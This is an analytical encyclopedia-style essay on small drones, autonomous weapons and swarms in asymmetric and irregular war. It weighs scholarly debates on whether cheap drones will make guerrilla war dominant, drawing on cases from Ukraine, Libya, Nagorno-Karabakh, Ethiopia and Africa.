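# Small autonomous drones and drone swarms in asymmetric conflict

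## Asymmetric conflict, small drones, autonomy and swarms

Since the mid-2010s, insurgents, militias and drug cartels have attacked armies, police forces and one another with small uncrewed aircraft, many of them adapted from consumer models. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 led both armies to mass-produce similar drones as weapons, and engineers on both sides have been writing software to automate parts of the pilot's job. Analysts disagree about where this leads. Some expect cheap drones to make guerrilla fighting the main form of war. Others think drones will change how wars are fought without changing who wins, or that the advantage will go to the states with the biggest factories. Some of the disagreement arises because people on every side use words like "asymmetric", "autonomous" and "swarm" loosely.

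### Kinds of conflict

An asymmetric conflict is fought between sides of very unequal military strength, and the weaker side avoids battle on the stronger side's terms. In an irregular war, at least one side is not a state's regular army or fights by ambush, raid and sabotage. Low-intensity conflict is organised armed violence below the level of sustained battle between large regular armies. Peer conflict is war between states of comparable strength, especially major powers. An armed group is an organised force that is not part of a recognised state, such as an insurgency, a militia or an armed cartel.

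These labels measure different things, so several can apply to one war, as they do in Ukraine. Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, measured inequality by multiplying each side's population by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because big powers have commitments elsewhere, and counted a war as asymmetric if the ratio was still at least 5 to 1. For the United States against North Vietnam, the ratio was 49 to 1. In early 2022 Russia had somewhat more than three times Ukraine's population and between four and five times its active troops, which gives a ratio of about 7 to 1 after halving. The war therefore began as an asymmetric one, but Ukraine then mobilised so many people that the ratio would probably now be below 5 to 1.

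The war in Ukraine is a high-intensity conflict between two regular armies along a front of about a thousand kilometres. But Ukraine fights like a guerrilla force where it is weakest. It has no conventional navy, yet it made Russia's Black Sea fleet disperse by using uncrewed boats and deception. In 2025 it attacked Russian bombers on their own airfields with drones that its agents had hidden in trucks. Because the war has both asymmetric and peer elements, anyone citing it as evidence about either should specify which part they mean.

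### Why weak sides sometimes win

The classic explanation for why insurgents defeat stronger states is that the two sides have unequal stakes. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, started from the fact that insurgents in places like Algeria and Vietnam could not invade the country that was occupying theirs. The war was therefore "total" for them and "limited" for the outside power, whose government had to weigh it against other demands on its money, soldiers and political support. Even at their peak in 1968, American troops in Vietnam made up less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population, and politics stopped Washington from sending more. On this account, insurgents win by staying in the field and increasing the burden of the war until the other government gives up, and casualties matter only once they cause political trouble at home. The French defeat at Dien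 Bien Phu in 1954 involved about 3 per cent of France's forces in Indochina, but it ended the French government's will to continue the war.

This argument applies to outside powers, which can withdraw. A government fighting rebels on its own soil usually can't, and Mack classed civil wars fought for survival as symmetric, along with the world wars. The distinction matters for drones because many of the armed groups that now fly them are fighting the government of the country they live in.

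Arreguín-Toft objected that strong states often convince themselves that everything is at stake, as Britain did in South Africa and the United States did in Vietnam, and that unequal stakes can't explain why weak sides have been winning more often over time. He attributes weak sides' victories to mismatched strategies. A direct approach targets the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect approach targets the enemy's will to fight. The weak side's indirect approach is guerrilla warfare, and the strong side's is what he calls barbarism, chiefly violence against civilians. In wars from 1800 to 1998, the strong side won 76 per cent of the time when both sides took the same kind of approach. When the approaches differed, the weak side won 63 per cent of the time, and the wars lasted 4.9 years on average, compared with 2.7 years when the approaches were the same.

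The finding is real, but it rests on few wars. The published percentages imply that only about 22 of some 170 wars had mismatched approaches. The weak side won around 14 of those and around 35 of the rest, so most of its victories came in wars that the theory expects the strong side to win, because there were so many more of them. The coding also favors the weak side by counting stalemates and unfinished wars as losses for the strong side. In both accounts, the weak side gains as a war becomes longer and more costly. A cheap weapon that can hurt a garrison without a fight in the open helps with both, though in neither account is the weapon the cause of victory.

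### The drones

A small drone is an uncrewed aircraft that one or a few people can carry and launch without a runway. The prices and ranges below are approximate and change quickly.

| Kind | Typical reach | Rough price | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera quadcopter | Several kilometres | One to a few thousand dollars | Scouting, correcting artillery fire, filming attacks |
| Bomb-dropping quadcopter | A few kilometres | The same, or more for heavy models | Dropping a grenade or mortar bomb, then returning |
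| Radio-controlled FPV drone | Up to 20 km or so | A few hundred dollars | Crashing into a vehicle, position or person |
| Fibre-optic FPV drone | Usually 5 to 20 km of cable | From about $300 | The same, where jamming is heavy |
| Long-range one-way attack drone | Hundreds of kilometres, often over 1,000 | Tens of thousands of dollars | Hitting depots, power stations and cities |

A quadcopter has four rotors and can hover, which makes it useful for observation. An FPV (first-person-view) drone is faster and harder to fly. Its pilot sees through its camera and usually crashes it into the target, so most fly only once. FPV drones used this way are one-way attack drones, a category that also includes long-range types such as the Iranian-designed Shahed. Fibre-optic FPV drones, which Russia first fielded in 2024, trail a hair-thin cable back to the pilot. The cable carries the video and commands,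 so there is no radio link to jam, but the spool reduces range and payload, and the cable can snag or break.

The Shahed is small only in a loose sense. It weighs around 200 kilograms, too much for a person to carry, and usually takes off from a rack on a truck. It belongs with the other small drones because it is cheap for its range and needs no airfield.

The Turkish Bayraktar TB2 is a different kind of drone, with a 12-metre wingspan and a price of around five million dollars. It takes off from a runway, fires guided weapons and returns to be used again. It also needs a ground station, trained crews and regular maintenance. Older drone systems can each take as many as 150 to 200 people to keep in operation, according to Richard Drake's *One Operator, Many Platforms* (2026), a commentary for the British defence institute RUSI. Organisations that can supply all of this and protect the runway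 are nearly always states. When someone writes that "drones" won or lost a war, it helps to check which kind they mean.

### Degrees of autonomy

Autonomy comes in degrees, and one aircraft can pass through several of them in a single flight.

Remote piloting is the lowest level of autonomy. An ordinary FPV drone goes where its pilot steers it, and if the video link drops in the last few hundred metres, the attack will probably miss. The next level is assisted flight, in which software handles some of the flying. A shop-bought camera quadcopter does this when it holds its position in the wind or flies home after losing the signal.

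Terminal guidance is software that steers a drone over the last stretch to a target a person has chosen. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law sells one such module, the TFL-1. The pilot clicks on a target, such as a vehicle, while the video still works, and the drone keeps heading for it after jamming has cut the link. The Kyiv Independent compares the technique to the focus tracking on a decent camera and calls it no great technological revolution. In September 2025, The Fourth Law and Vyriy Drone, a large Ukrainian manufacturer, announced mass production of FPV drones with terminal guidance on board, the newsletter Ukraine's Arms Monitor reported. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who heads The Fourth Law, considers terminal guidance the first of five steps toward drones that need no pilot.

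The highest level of autonomy is autonomous target selection, in which people set an area or a class of target beforehand and the drone's software chooses what to attack. The US Defense Department similarly defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". Israel's Harpy, which homes in on radar signals, fits that definition, and Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) use it in *Stop Saying "AI"* to show that the capability is not new.

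*Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026) points out that the American definition covers even landmines. In 2017, Britain's defence ministry reserved "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which allowed it to declare that it had no fully autonomous weapons. Depending on the definition, then, autonomous weapons have existed for decades or do not exist yet. The harder and newer problem is getting a cheap drone with a camera to pick out a tank or a soldier, since neither broadcasts a signal the way a radar does. Whether small drones have already killed people this way in Ukraine is disputed, and Small Wars Journal (2026) argues that armies may start adapting to the possibility before anyone settles the facts.

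### Mass, coordinated groups and swarms

In March 2026 Russia sent almost a thousand drones against Ukraine in its largest raid up to then. Such attacks are better described as mass attacks than as swarms, the term news reports often use, because each drone follows its own pilot or preset route. The military expert quoted in UNN's *Is there a threat of FPV drone strikes on rear cities* made this point about the March raid. The mistake goes back at least to January 2018, when some Western outlets announced the first swarm attack after 13 home-made drones flew at two Russian bases in Syria. Air & Space Magazine's *When is a Drone Swarm Not a Swarm?* called those drones a loose formation.

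Saturation means attacking with more drones at one time than a defence can engage, and launching a large number doesn't guarantee it. Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, who runs electronic and cyber warfare for Ukraine's armed forces, told Rozouvan (2026), in *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*, that Russia launches hundreds of drones together, but after 200 kilometres they no longer arrive together, and the gaps give Ukrainian crews time to react.

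The supply of pilots also limits the number of piloted drones a force can fly at once, because each extra aircraft needs another pilot. Drake puts the training for traditional remotely piloted weapons at three to four weeks per operator. This has led to interest in coordinated groups, where one operator gives several drones a task ("search this area", "strike there") and software plans the routes and spacing. The Ukrainian-American company Swarmer makes such software. According to Straight Arrow News' *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drone swarms against Russian forces*, one Ukrainian officer's unit had used it more than a hundred times in a year, mostly with three drones, sometimes with as many as eight, and in tests with 25. People still choose the targets, and Swarmer's American chief executive, Alex Fink, says in Kyiv Post's *Sci-Fi or Battlefield Reality?* that the company does not want its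 systems making that decision.

A true swarm is a group of drones that share information and adjust to one another. Swarmer's Serhii Kupriienko uses a stricter definition, reported by Ukraine's Arms Monitor, in which every drone has the full picture of all the others and the group has no leader or single point of failure. Pavlenko's definition adds that the drones strike without an operator. Scientific American's *How Drone Swarms Work* distinguishes a swarm from a mass launch by whether the drones identify targets without continuous human steering.

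These definitions confuse how the drones coordinate with who picks the target. A swarm could search a valley with nobody steering it and still leave every attack decision to a human. A single Harpy, which isn't part of a swarm, attacks without a human choosing the particular radar.

Definitions also explain most of the contradictory reporting. Swarmer says its early swarm technology has been in combat since April 2024, while Pavlenko said in July 2026 that swarming software exists but "is not combat proven yet". Both can be right, because Pavlenko means swarms that fly without pilots. The dispute about Russia is factual. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (May 2026), another Ukrainian expert said that Russian drones now change their routes in mid-air using mesh radio, in which each aircraft relays signals for the rest. Pavlenko agrees that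 some Russian weapons carry mesh radios for command and control, but still doesn't call the result a swarm. He is right if the mesh only relays orders from a human controller, but if one drone's discovery automatically reroutes the others, the attack has at least begun to be a swarm.

Swarming was a way of fighting long before drones existed. *Swarming and the Future of Conflict* (2000), by Arquilla and Ronfeldt, two analysts at the American research organisation RAND, described it as one of four basic forms of battle, alongside the chaotic melee, massing and manoeuvre. Small, scattered units converge on a target from all directions, strike, disperse and prepare to strike again. Mongol horsemen fought this way, and so did German submarines in the Atlantic. Swarming needs good communication above all, so Arquilla and Ronfeldt expected the information age to favour it. By 2003, in RAND's *Swarming*,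 they were complaining that some in the military saw swarming narrowly, as a matter of autonomous machines.

By their standard, a dozen insurgents are swarming if they fly a dozen ordinary FPV drones at an outpost from every side, vanish, and come back two days later, though an engineer would not call this a swarm. Swarming doesn't always work. German submarines lost the Battle of the Atlantic, and the Zulus, who also attacked this way, lost to the British in 1879.

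### What "dominate" can mean

The boldest forecast about small drones is that low-intensity drone war will dominate future conflict. "Dominate" could mean that such wars will be the most numerous, cause the most deaths, take up the most military planning and spending, or do the most to change the international order. Evidence for one of these doesn't necessarily support the others.

A forecast that most wars will be small, asymmetric ones would be easy to fulfil, because small wars were already the most common kind when Major Robert Cassidy studied Russia's campaigns in Afghanistan and Chechnya for the US Army, well before insurgents had FPV drones. A forecast about drones has to add something to that, for instance that drones will cause more small wars or prolong them. A forecast about deaths is different, because one big war can kill more people than dozens of small ones combined. Such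 a forecast must also specify whether it covers everyone who dies in a war where drones are used, or only the people drones kill.

Governments plan and spend for the war they fear most, which may not be the kind they fight most often. The foreword to Cassidy's study criticizes the US Army's cultural preference for the "big war". Arreguín-Toft is more forgiving. He argues that if the United States and the Soviet Union each saw the other as the main threat, it made sense for both to build armies for Europe, even though those armies were badly suited to guerrilla wars. Wars fought with small drones could easily be the most frequent kind and still get a minor share of defense spending.

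The effect on the international order is the hardest to measure. A war between the United States and China might never happen, but it could change that order greatly if it did. Small wars have also changed it in some ways. France and Portugal lost empires through them, and Vietnam affected American politics more than one would expect from the number of troops involved.

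## The view that cheap drones will make irregular war the main form of war

The forecast that low-intensity drone war will dominate joins two arguments that grew up separately. The older one is that war between states is dying out and irregular war is replacing it. The newer one is that cheap technology is spreading lethal power to groups that never had it. Combined, and put as strongly as possible, they run like this:

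1. Most wars are already internal or irregular, and nuclear weapons deter the major powers from fighting each other.
2. Cheap drones give weak forces the precision and air power that only states used to have.
3. Autonomy will remove the remaining limits, which are the need for trained pilots, the dependence on radio links and the small number of drones a force can fly at once.
4. Defending against drones costs more than attacking with them.
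5. So weak sides will fight more often and last longer, while strong states will avoid open war and prefer deniable drone war through proxies.

### The decline of war between states

The first premise comes mainly from the Israeli military historian Martin van Creveld, who published *The Transformation of War* in 1991. In *Through a Glass, Darkly* (2000), he argued that before 1945 a state could protect itself by defeating its enemy, but that a crushing victory over an enemy with even a few usable nuclear weapons may be the most dangerous outcome for the winner. He thinks the fear of escalation then spread until nuclear states and their main allies could hardly fight each other.

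Van Creveld's evidence is that armed forces have shrunk. Germany invaded the Soviet Union in 1941 with 144 divisions, and he doubts that any state since 1945 has used more than twenty in one campaign. The United States built about 75,000 military aircraft a year from 1942 to 1945, while its air force bought 127 in 1995. Modern aircraft cost more, but he argues that rich countries could still afford far more of them if they felt threatened, and he takes the low numbers as a sign that they don't.

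Van Creveld also argues that armies built for big wars are bad at small ones. The Germans found in occupied Yugoslavia and Russia that tanks and bombers were nearly useless against guerrillas who dispersed, and the French, Americans and Soviets later found the same. Arreguín-Toft also found that weak sides won more often over time, but van Creveld goes too far when he writes that modern state forces lost whenever they fought insurgencies after 1945. His list includes the Indian army's failure in Sri Lanka, where the Sri Lankan army later destroyed the Tamil Tigers in 2009.

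Mary Kaldor of the London School of Economics reaches a similar conclusion for different reasons. She argues that each side in the old wars was trying to win, whereas armed groups in what she calls "new wars" gain more from the violence than they would from winning. They make money from checkpoints, looting and hostages, and fear helps them win followers for extremist politics, so the wars are very hard to end. She blames the decline of the state's legitimacy for these wars. In an interview, Green European Journal's *The New Logic of Warfare*, she called all notions of nuclear deterrence "imaginary", so she accepts the part of premise 1 about irregular wars but rejects the part about nuclear weapons. She worries about drones and mentioned their use by the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, but they are a late addition to a theory she published in 1999.

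Sean McFate, a former American paratrooper and military contractor who became a professor of strategy, states this view most bluntly. The first of the ten rules in his book *The New Rules of War* (McFate 2019) is "Conventional war is dead". He drew the rules from what he calls an age of "durable disorder", in which conflicts smoulder without ending. His model is Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014. Moscow had sent tank columns into Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968, but in Crimea it used special forces, soldiers without insignia, and propaganda. McFate thinks deniability now matters more than firepower. He therefore accepts much of premise 5, but his deniable weapon is the mercenary. He mocks the Pentagon for spending money on robots, so it would be odd to attribute premises 2, 3 or 4 to him.

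### The spread of lethal power

The second premise comes from people who study technology more than the decline of the state. The terrorism scholar Audrey Kurth Cronin wrote about "open" technologies, roughly those that ordinary people can get hold of and adapt. In *Power to the People*, Cronin (2020) argues that armed groups have better weapons and are also taking over jobs that only state militaries used to do, such as mobilising large numbers of people, striking at a distance and making separate systems work together.

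T. X. Hammes, a retired US Marine officer, has argued for a decade that swarms of small, smart weapons could overwhelm a few expensive ones. In *Technologies Converge and Power Diffuses* (2016), he expected this to greatly increase what "smaller political entities" can do. In a later essay for the Hoover Institution, he argued that insurgents mostly use technology that local shops sell and repair. He worked with ten insurgent groups in the 1980s, and all of them refused the advanced equipment that Washington urged them to take, because they wouldn't risk their lives on equipment they didn't know. Commercial drones date from the late 1990s, but insurgents only began scouting with them in 2014 and attacking with them in 2016, after hobbyists worldwide had taken them up. If Hammes is right, armed groups will also get autonomy late, once it is an ordinary feature of consumer drones.

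He does expect them to use it with fewer scruples than Western governments, which are still debating whether a person must be able to call off an attack. This makes him the main proponent of premise 3. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From Sling and Stone to Autonomous Drone* names two other scholars, Paul Scharre and Sarah Kreps, who also think autonomous weapons will tend to favor the weaker side, and explains what all three have left unproved.

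Autonomous drones could help the poorer side in a war, even though the richer side can buy more of them, if they have diminishing returns. Suppose a government flies ten times as many drones as the rebels do. If that makes its drone force ten times as useful as theirs, the old gap between them remains. If it makes the force only three times as useful, the gap narrows. Nuclear weapons have steeply diminishing returns, since a small arsenal deters almost as well as a large one, but nobody knows how the usefulness of a drone force grows with its size.

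Autonomy can also help governments find rebels. A false alert from video analysis software is much easier to tolerate than a mistaken attack, so autonomous surveillance may become reliable enough to use before autonomous killing does. Constant surveillance hurts insurgents more than governments, because insurgents depend on hiding, while the locations of ministries and barracks are already known. I think this is the most serious gap in premise 3, and it has little to do with whether the weapons work.

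Past inventions are a poor guide to whether this will happen. Late in the nineteenth century, some French naval theorists thought cheap torpedo boats would defeat the big British fleet, but navies then developed nets, quick-firing guns and destroyers to counter them. Van Creveld describes how a handful of machine guns let the British wipe out whole columns of Sudanese fighters at Omdurman in the 1890s, yet the Georgetown article concludes from earlier research that machine guns have probably helped insurgents more than the armies fighting them.

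Premise 4 and the claim of a lost monopoly date mostly from the past two years. In a policy brief for the Egmont Institute (2026), a Belgian research organisation, Delina Goxho argues that Western states once treated armed drones as theirs alone and no longer can. To illustrate the cost exchange, she cites the Gulf in March 2026, where defenders fired Patriot missiles worth about $4 million each at Iranian Shaheds worth about $50,000 each. The Cipher Brief's *America Is Fighting the Wrong Drone War* makes the same case, but concedes that cheap drones "aren't winning wars outright". Kai Gilmour Gath, a veteran of the British and Ukrainian forces, applies the argument to insurgents in Small Wars Journal's *Guerrillas With FPV Drones* (2026), saying that FPV drones would give Kurdish fighters "low-cost precision airpower", which guerrillas have nearly always lacked.

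But a state can lose its monopoly on air power and still keep most of its advantage in the air. Much of the Egmont Institute brief is about governments that bought drones and used them against rebels and civilians. In Ethiopia's Amhara region alone, government drone strikes have killed at least 669 people since 2023. An analyst told the broadcaster RFE/RL that the attacking states in the Iran war gained almost total air superiority even though Iranian drones kept getting through. The Patriot example also involves one state attacking others. Insurgents must defend themselves against drones too, usually without Patriots, so premise 4 can also work against them.

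Several writers hold parts of premise 5. Stratfor's *Drones Are Redefining Asymmetric Warfare* (2025) says that drones help smaller states survive and keep inflicting damage on stronger ones. Goxho writes that leaders find it easier to order a strike when no pilot is at risk, and that Western governments turned to drones and proxies after Iraq and Afghanistan to avoid casualties of their own. Deniability is often weak, though, since she can name the likely foreign suppliers of both sides in Sudan's civil war. Hammes expects insurgencies to last for decades, but mainly because they are increasingly about identity and borders. He also insists that American failures against insurgents came from bad strategy, which better tactics or weapons would not have fixed.

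None of these writers holds all five premises. Hammes comes closest, but he disagrees with the conclusion. Hammes (2020) writes in *Key Technologies and the Revolution of Small, Smart, and Cheap* that such weapons "may come to dominate Great Power conflicts", which assumes that great powers will still fight each other. Van Creveld and McFate claim that conventional war is finished, but neither bases this claim on drones. The full argument combines claims from different writers, and McFate's confidence that conventional war is finished does not support Hammes's expectations about autonomy.

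### From "more common" to "more important"

The number of premises the forecast needs depends on what "dominate" means. If it means only that irregular wars will be the most numerous, the first half of premise 1 is enough. A forecast that gives drones a role needs premises 2 and 5, and evidence that some groups now fighting would otherwise have stayed quiet or given up. Evidence that existing rebels have switched from roadside bombs to drones isn't enough.

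A forecast about deaths depends on much more. Premise 5 and nuclear deterrence must both hold every year, because the deaths from one big war would make the forecast wrong. Deterrence between nuclear powers also does not stop one of them from invading a country without nuclear weapons. Van Creveld allowed for such wars, but he expected them to involve only technologically backward countries, because he thought any important state could build a bomb. Ukraine, which has a large nuclear industry, does not fit that description well.

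McFate complains that the United States spends perhaps most of its defense budget preparing for conventional war, so by his own account irregular war does not dominate military spending, though he thinks it should. But conventional wars may be rare partly because strong states prepare for them. *It's Time to Get Sneaky* (McFate, 2022), written after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, recommends keeping America's conventional forces as a deterrent. If those forces help push rivals toward sabotage and proxies, the rarity of conventional war is a weak argument for cutting them.

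Van Creveld saw that the frequency of irregular wars would not by itself show that they shape the international order. According to Publishers Weekly's *Transformation of War*, he argued that low-intensity conflicts since 1945 had also been far more significant than conventional wars, both in casualties and in political results. His best evidence is the end of the European empires. In London Review of Books' *Famous Last Screams*, the historian Michael Howard replied that such methods drove out colonial rulers whose own people didn't much want to stay, but were only "a manageable nuisance" in developed societies. Mack makes a similar point about outside powers that can go home. The past therefore supports the forecast only if drones help rebels against governments that can't leave, or if foreign interventions stay common.

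Even then, irregular war being more common would make it more important only if the rare big war doesn't come, or doesn't change much if it does. The five premises don't include this assumption.

### Earlier forecasts and the war in Ukraine

People have predicted the end of large wars many times. Howard recalled that the British journalist H. N. Brailsford saw no further danger of war between Europe's great powers in the spring of 1914, and that the politician Samuel Hoare announced a golden age at the start of 1939. Van Creveld's 1991 book suggested that large-scale conventional war might be "at its last gasp", but within months of its American publication the Gulf War brought together nearly a million troops. He added a line to the British edition calling that war "the last scream of the American eagle". Howard did not expect another large war soon either, but he wondered what would happen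 once Russia was a great power again.

Porter (2023), in *Out of the Shadows*, collected later forecasts. In 2009 General David Richards, the new head of Britain's armed forces, asked why China or Russia would risk everything they had achieved on a conventional confrontation, and expected them to use cyberattacks and guerrilla proxies instead. In 2017 the scholar Antoine Bousquet published an essay, "The Battlefield is Dead", while Russia and Ukraine were already fighting in the Donbas. McFate's book followed in 2019. In November 2021 another writer judged that conventional war had "fallen out of fashion". Three months later Russia invaded Ukraine with its largest deployed force since the Second World War, and it later called up 300,000 more men.

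Porter doesn't deny that states use proxies, sabotage and disinformation. He objects that the forecasters thought technology and globalisation decide the form of war, and forgot that governments choose it according to what they want and how badly they want it. A state that wants to take Taiwan needs ships and troops to land there, and hacking can't replace them. The same objection can be made to the drone argument, because those who make it also start from a tool and use it to predict the kind of war people will fight.

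McFate wrote in March 2022 that Russia's invasion of Ukraine was the first conventional war in forty years, that its conventional phase would end, and that "sneaky war" was still the future. His count leaves out the Gulf War, and the conventional phase has lasted for years. His stronger point is that one invasion doesn't make conventional wars common. Porter responds that a theory of future war that missed the biggest war in a generation failed where it mattered most. That seems right if the theory was about which wars are most important. It would be unfair if the theory was only about how often each kind of war occurs, but "conventional war is dead" is a stronger claim than that.

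In *Will Russia Win?* (June 2022), van Creveld admitted that he had expected Russia to lose, partly because occupiers nearly always lose to guerrillas. He then saw that the Ukrainians were trying to match Russia tank for tank and gun for gun instead of fighting as guerrillas. He called this a "sure recipe for defeat" and now rated Russia's chances as fairly good. Four years later, RFE/RL was describing a near stalemate. Ukraine, the weaker state, had held out for years in a largely conventional war, which van Creveld's theory gave little reason to expect.

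Kaldor's answer is the most consistent. She says that "old" and "new" describe two logics of war, and that she never meant them to describe earlier and present wars. In *Russia-Ukraine*, she thought that the invasion had begun along old lines but could decay into a new war, with looting, ethnic hatred and no end in sight. In *Ukraine, Russia and new wars*, Cooper and Kaldor call it formally an old war in which Russia is a typical new-war actor. They add that Ukraine's legitimate institutions have kept the two sides from sharing an interest in endless violence. The distinction between logics is useful for thinking about what Ukraine could lose, but it doesn't show which kind of war will be more frequent or more deadly. Kaldor's defense of her theory therefore removes much of the support that the theory seemed to give premise 1.

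The recent writers on drones could reply that, unlike the earlier forecasters, they can point to a weapon that has already changed the battlefield. Porter's article is dated on this point. He stressed Ukraine's need for artillery and tanks when the two armies were together firing at least 25,000 shells a day. By 2026 the Egmont Institute brief was attributing about three-quarters of Russian battlefield casualties to drones. But both armies are large, mobilised and supplied by national industries, and they are fighting the kind of war that the earlier forecasters had declared finished.

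## The view that drones change how wars are fought but not who wins

A weapon can cause most of the casualties in a war without deciding who wins, especially if both sides have it. Sceptics accept that drones have changed daily life at the front, but they think victory still goes to the side with better training, a wider range of weapons or stronger foreign backers. Most of their research is about large drones such as the Bayraktar TB2, so it may not apply to quadcopters and FPV drones.

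### Hiding and finding

The theory behind this view comes from *Military Power* (2004) by the American political scientist Stephen Biddle. Shortly before the First World War, guns came to fire so fast and accurately that troops could hardly cross open ground and live. Armies eventually learned to move again, using what Biddle calls the "modern system". Small units spread out and advance from cover to cover while others fire to keep the enemy down, and infantry, armour and artillery support one another (combined arms). Commanders also keep reserves and defend in depth. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) quotes Biddle's claim that these methods "sharply reduce vulnerability to even twenty-first century weapons and sensors". If he is right, a new weapon mainly hurts armies that are bad at hiding.

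Calcara and colleagues apply the same reasoning to the air. Since the 1960s, radar and guided missiles have made it extremely dangerous to fly over a defended area. An aircraft has almost nothing to hide behind and stands out against the sky. Air defences are easier to hide, but a radar that searches for aircraft also reveals its own position. Each side therefore tries to find the other without being found. Drones are part of this contest too, and they are vulnerable because missiles can shoot them down and jammers can cut their links to their pilots.

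Calcara and colleagues looked for three signs that drones had revolutionised war: drones getting past air defences, weaker sides relying on them more than stronger ones, and close combat fading. They concluded that none of these had appeared in Libya, Syria or Nagorno-Karabakh, wars that drone enthusiasts often cite.

In Libya, the government in Tripoli and the eastern forces of Khalifa Haftar fought over the capital in 2019 and 2020. Turkey gave the government twelve TB2 drones in mid-2019, but Haftar had Russian-made air defences supplied by the United Arab Emirates, and his side destroyed nearly all the new drones within months. The balance changed after November 2019, when Turkey sent anti-aircraft missiles, jamming equipment and operators. The jamming blinded Haftar's air defences, the government's drones could attack again, and the siege of Tripoli ended. Even so, the government lost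 22 of its 24 drones over the campaign.

Azerbaijan had other advantages besides drones when it defeated Armenia in Nagorno-Karabakh in 2020. Its drones destroyed around sixty air defence systems early in the war, which makes the victory look more like a revolution in warfare, but Azerbaijan was also spending more than three times as much on defence as Armenia, whose missile batteries were mostly Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s. Azerbaijan also converted old crop dusters to fly without pilots and used them to expose Armenian radars. Armenian troops moved in large groups in daylight. The most important battle was for the city of Shusha, which about 400 Azerbaijani special forces reached on foot after five days in forests and ravines. They fought in the streets in fog, which kept Azerbaijan's drones out of the battle.

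These cases are strong evidence that drones don't win wars alone. But they cover only drones that weigh more than 600 kilograms, and *Military drones, air defence, and the hider-finder competition in air warfare* (Calcara, Zaccagnini and colleagues, 2023) restates the argument for similar types, such as the TB2 and the American Reaper. Armed groups rarely get such drones without a state's help, so the drones unsurprisingly gave an advantage to whichever side had the better sponsor. The 2022 article mentions the small drones that Islamic State and other groups flew in Syria, but treats them as too short-ranged and lightly armed to have mattered much. It was also published before either army in Ukraine had FPV drones in large numbers. The article also judges skill partly by results. Unless someone can tell beforehand which army has mastered the modern system, the theory can explain any outcome.

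James Patton Rogers and James Wesley Hutto cite Ethiopia against this view in *The drone revolution?*. Late in 2021, rebels from the Tigray region had advanced to about 85 miles from the capital, and Britain and France were telling their citizens to leave. The government then acquired large drones from Turkey, Iran and the United Arab Emirates. About a dozen at a time patrolled the one paved road that supplied the rebels, who retreated some 270 miles. Rogers and Hutto think Ethiopia might have a very different government today without those drones. Government ground offensives also contributed to the retreat. Two other scholars, Ash Rossiter and Brendon Cannon, attribute much of the air campaign to ordinary combat aircraft, though Rogers and Hutto see little evidence for that. Even with these doubts, Ethiopia is hard to reconcile with the claim that drones never affect who wins, though it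 doesn't support the idea that they favour rebels.

### Small drones in Ukraine

Some sceptics have extended the argument to small drones. According to War Room, the online journal of the US Army War College, FPV drones reportedly account for only 10 to 15 per cent of the vehicles destroyed in Ukraine, and most of their strikes on armour come after mines or anti-tank missiles have already stopped the vehicle. The Africa Center for Strategic Studies' *Military Drone Proliferation Marks Destabilizing Shift in Africa's Armed Conflicts* (2025) attributes 70 per cent of battlefield deaths and injuries in Ukraine in 2024 to drones. The two figures can both be right, because the second counts people rather than vehicles. When a mine stops a tank and a drone then destroys it, the two weapons are working together much as Biddle would expect.

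*Evolution Not Revolution* (Center for a New American Security, 2024) found that drones had given neither side in Ukraine a decisive edge, partly because each kept responding to the other's innovations. It also noted that most drones there had human pilots, were not broadly networked and had only local effects. That described early 2024, and the mass production of terminal guidance has since begun to change the pilot's role.

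The best reply to Biddle comes from the same CNAS research, which reported that drones make it difficult to concentrate forces, achieve surprise and attack. The modern system mattered in 1918 because it let armies advance again under heavy fire. If drones watch the front all the time, dispersed infantry may survive but be unable to gather for an attack, and the system would no longer let armies advance under fire. A sceptic can answer that neither army in Ukraine practises the system well enough. That may be true, but the same explanation would fit any result.

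Rogers and Hutto side with the sceptics on Ukraine, arguing that no single technology can decide a war between two industrialised armies that commit everything they have. But they also describe how Ukraine turned to drones when it was running short of artillery shells. Calcara and colleagues had warned that drones alone could not make up for a weaker army. Ukraine never had to test this, because it also had artillery, air defences and Western aid. A separate question is how long Ukraine would have held out without small drones, which may matter more to a country fighting to survive.

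### Drones against insurgents

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, former US Marine officer Matthew Cancian compared the two sides' drones in Turkey's 2021 operation against the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK) in northern Iraq. The PKK dropped modified mortar shells and grenades from small drones. One attack on a Turkish outpost may have damaged a truck or two, which a roadside bomb could have done as well. Turkey's large drones and other aircraft stopped the PKK from gathering in groups of a hundred or more, so it attacked in teams and squads that could do only limited harm. Cancian concluded that drones favour "a determined counterinsurgent". But Turkey still needed infantry to clear tunnels, and by 2020 it had 37 outposts in Iraq.

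Cancian based his judgment of the PKK's drones on their poor accuracy, noting that drones which drop explosives are only a little more accurate than older methods. Drones that crash into their targets don't have this weakness, which is why Kai Gilmour Gath, writing after several years of FPV fighting in Ukraine, expected much more from Kurdish guerrillas with drones than Cancian did. But Turkey's aircraft can still watch the mountains for hours, as Cancian also pointed out, and FPV drones don't help guerrillas hide from them.

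Research on Africa is almost entirely about the large drones that governments have bought since 2019. *The Myth of the Gamechanger* (Kurtz, Lacher and Tull, 2025), a policy brief linked to the German institute SWP, argues that these drones give a clear strategic advantage only if the enemy has no drones or air defences, fights in the open, and has nowhere to hide. In Mali, drone strikes rose from 21 to 48 in a year, but jihadists who live among the population and move in small groups kept expanding. All three conditions hold in Chad, where rebels have to drive hundreds of kilometres across open country from neighbouring states. French warplanes destroyed much of one rebel column there in 2019. Chad bought Turkish drones in 2023 and decided the next year to end France's military presence.

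No large rebel column has yet faced Chad's drones. Kurtz and colleagues suggest that the biggest effect of such drones may be on offensives that rebels never launch. This possibility is a problem for the sceptics' case, because looking only at wars in progress leaves out any wars that drones prevented. Kurtz and colleagues also leave open whether small drones help weaker sides, calling the question disputed and outside their scope.

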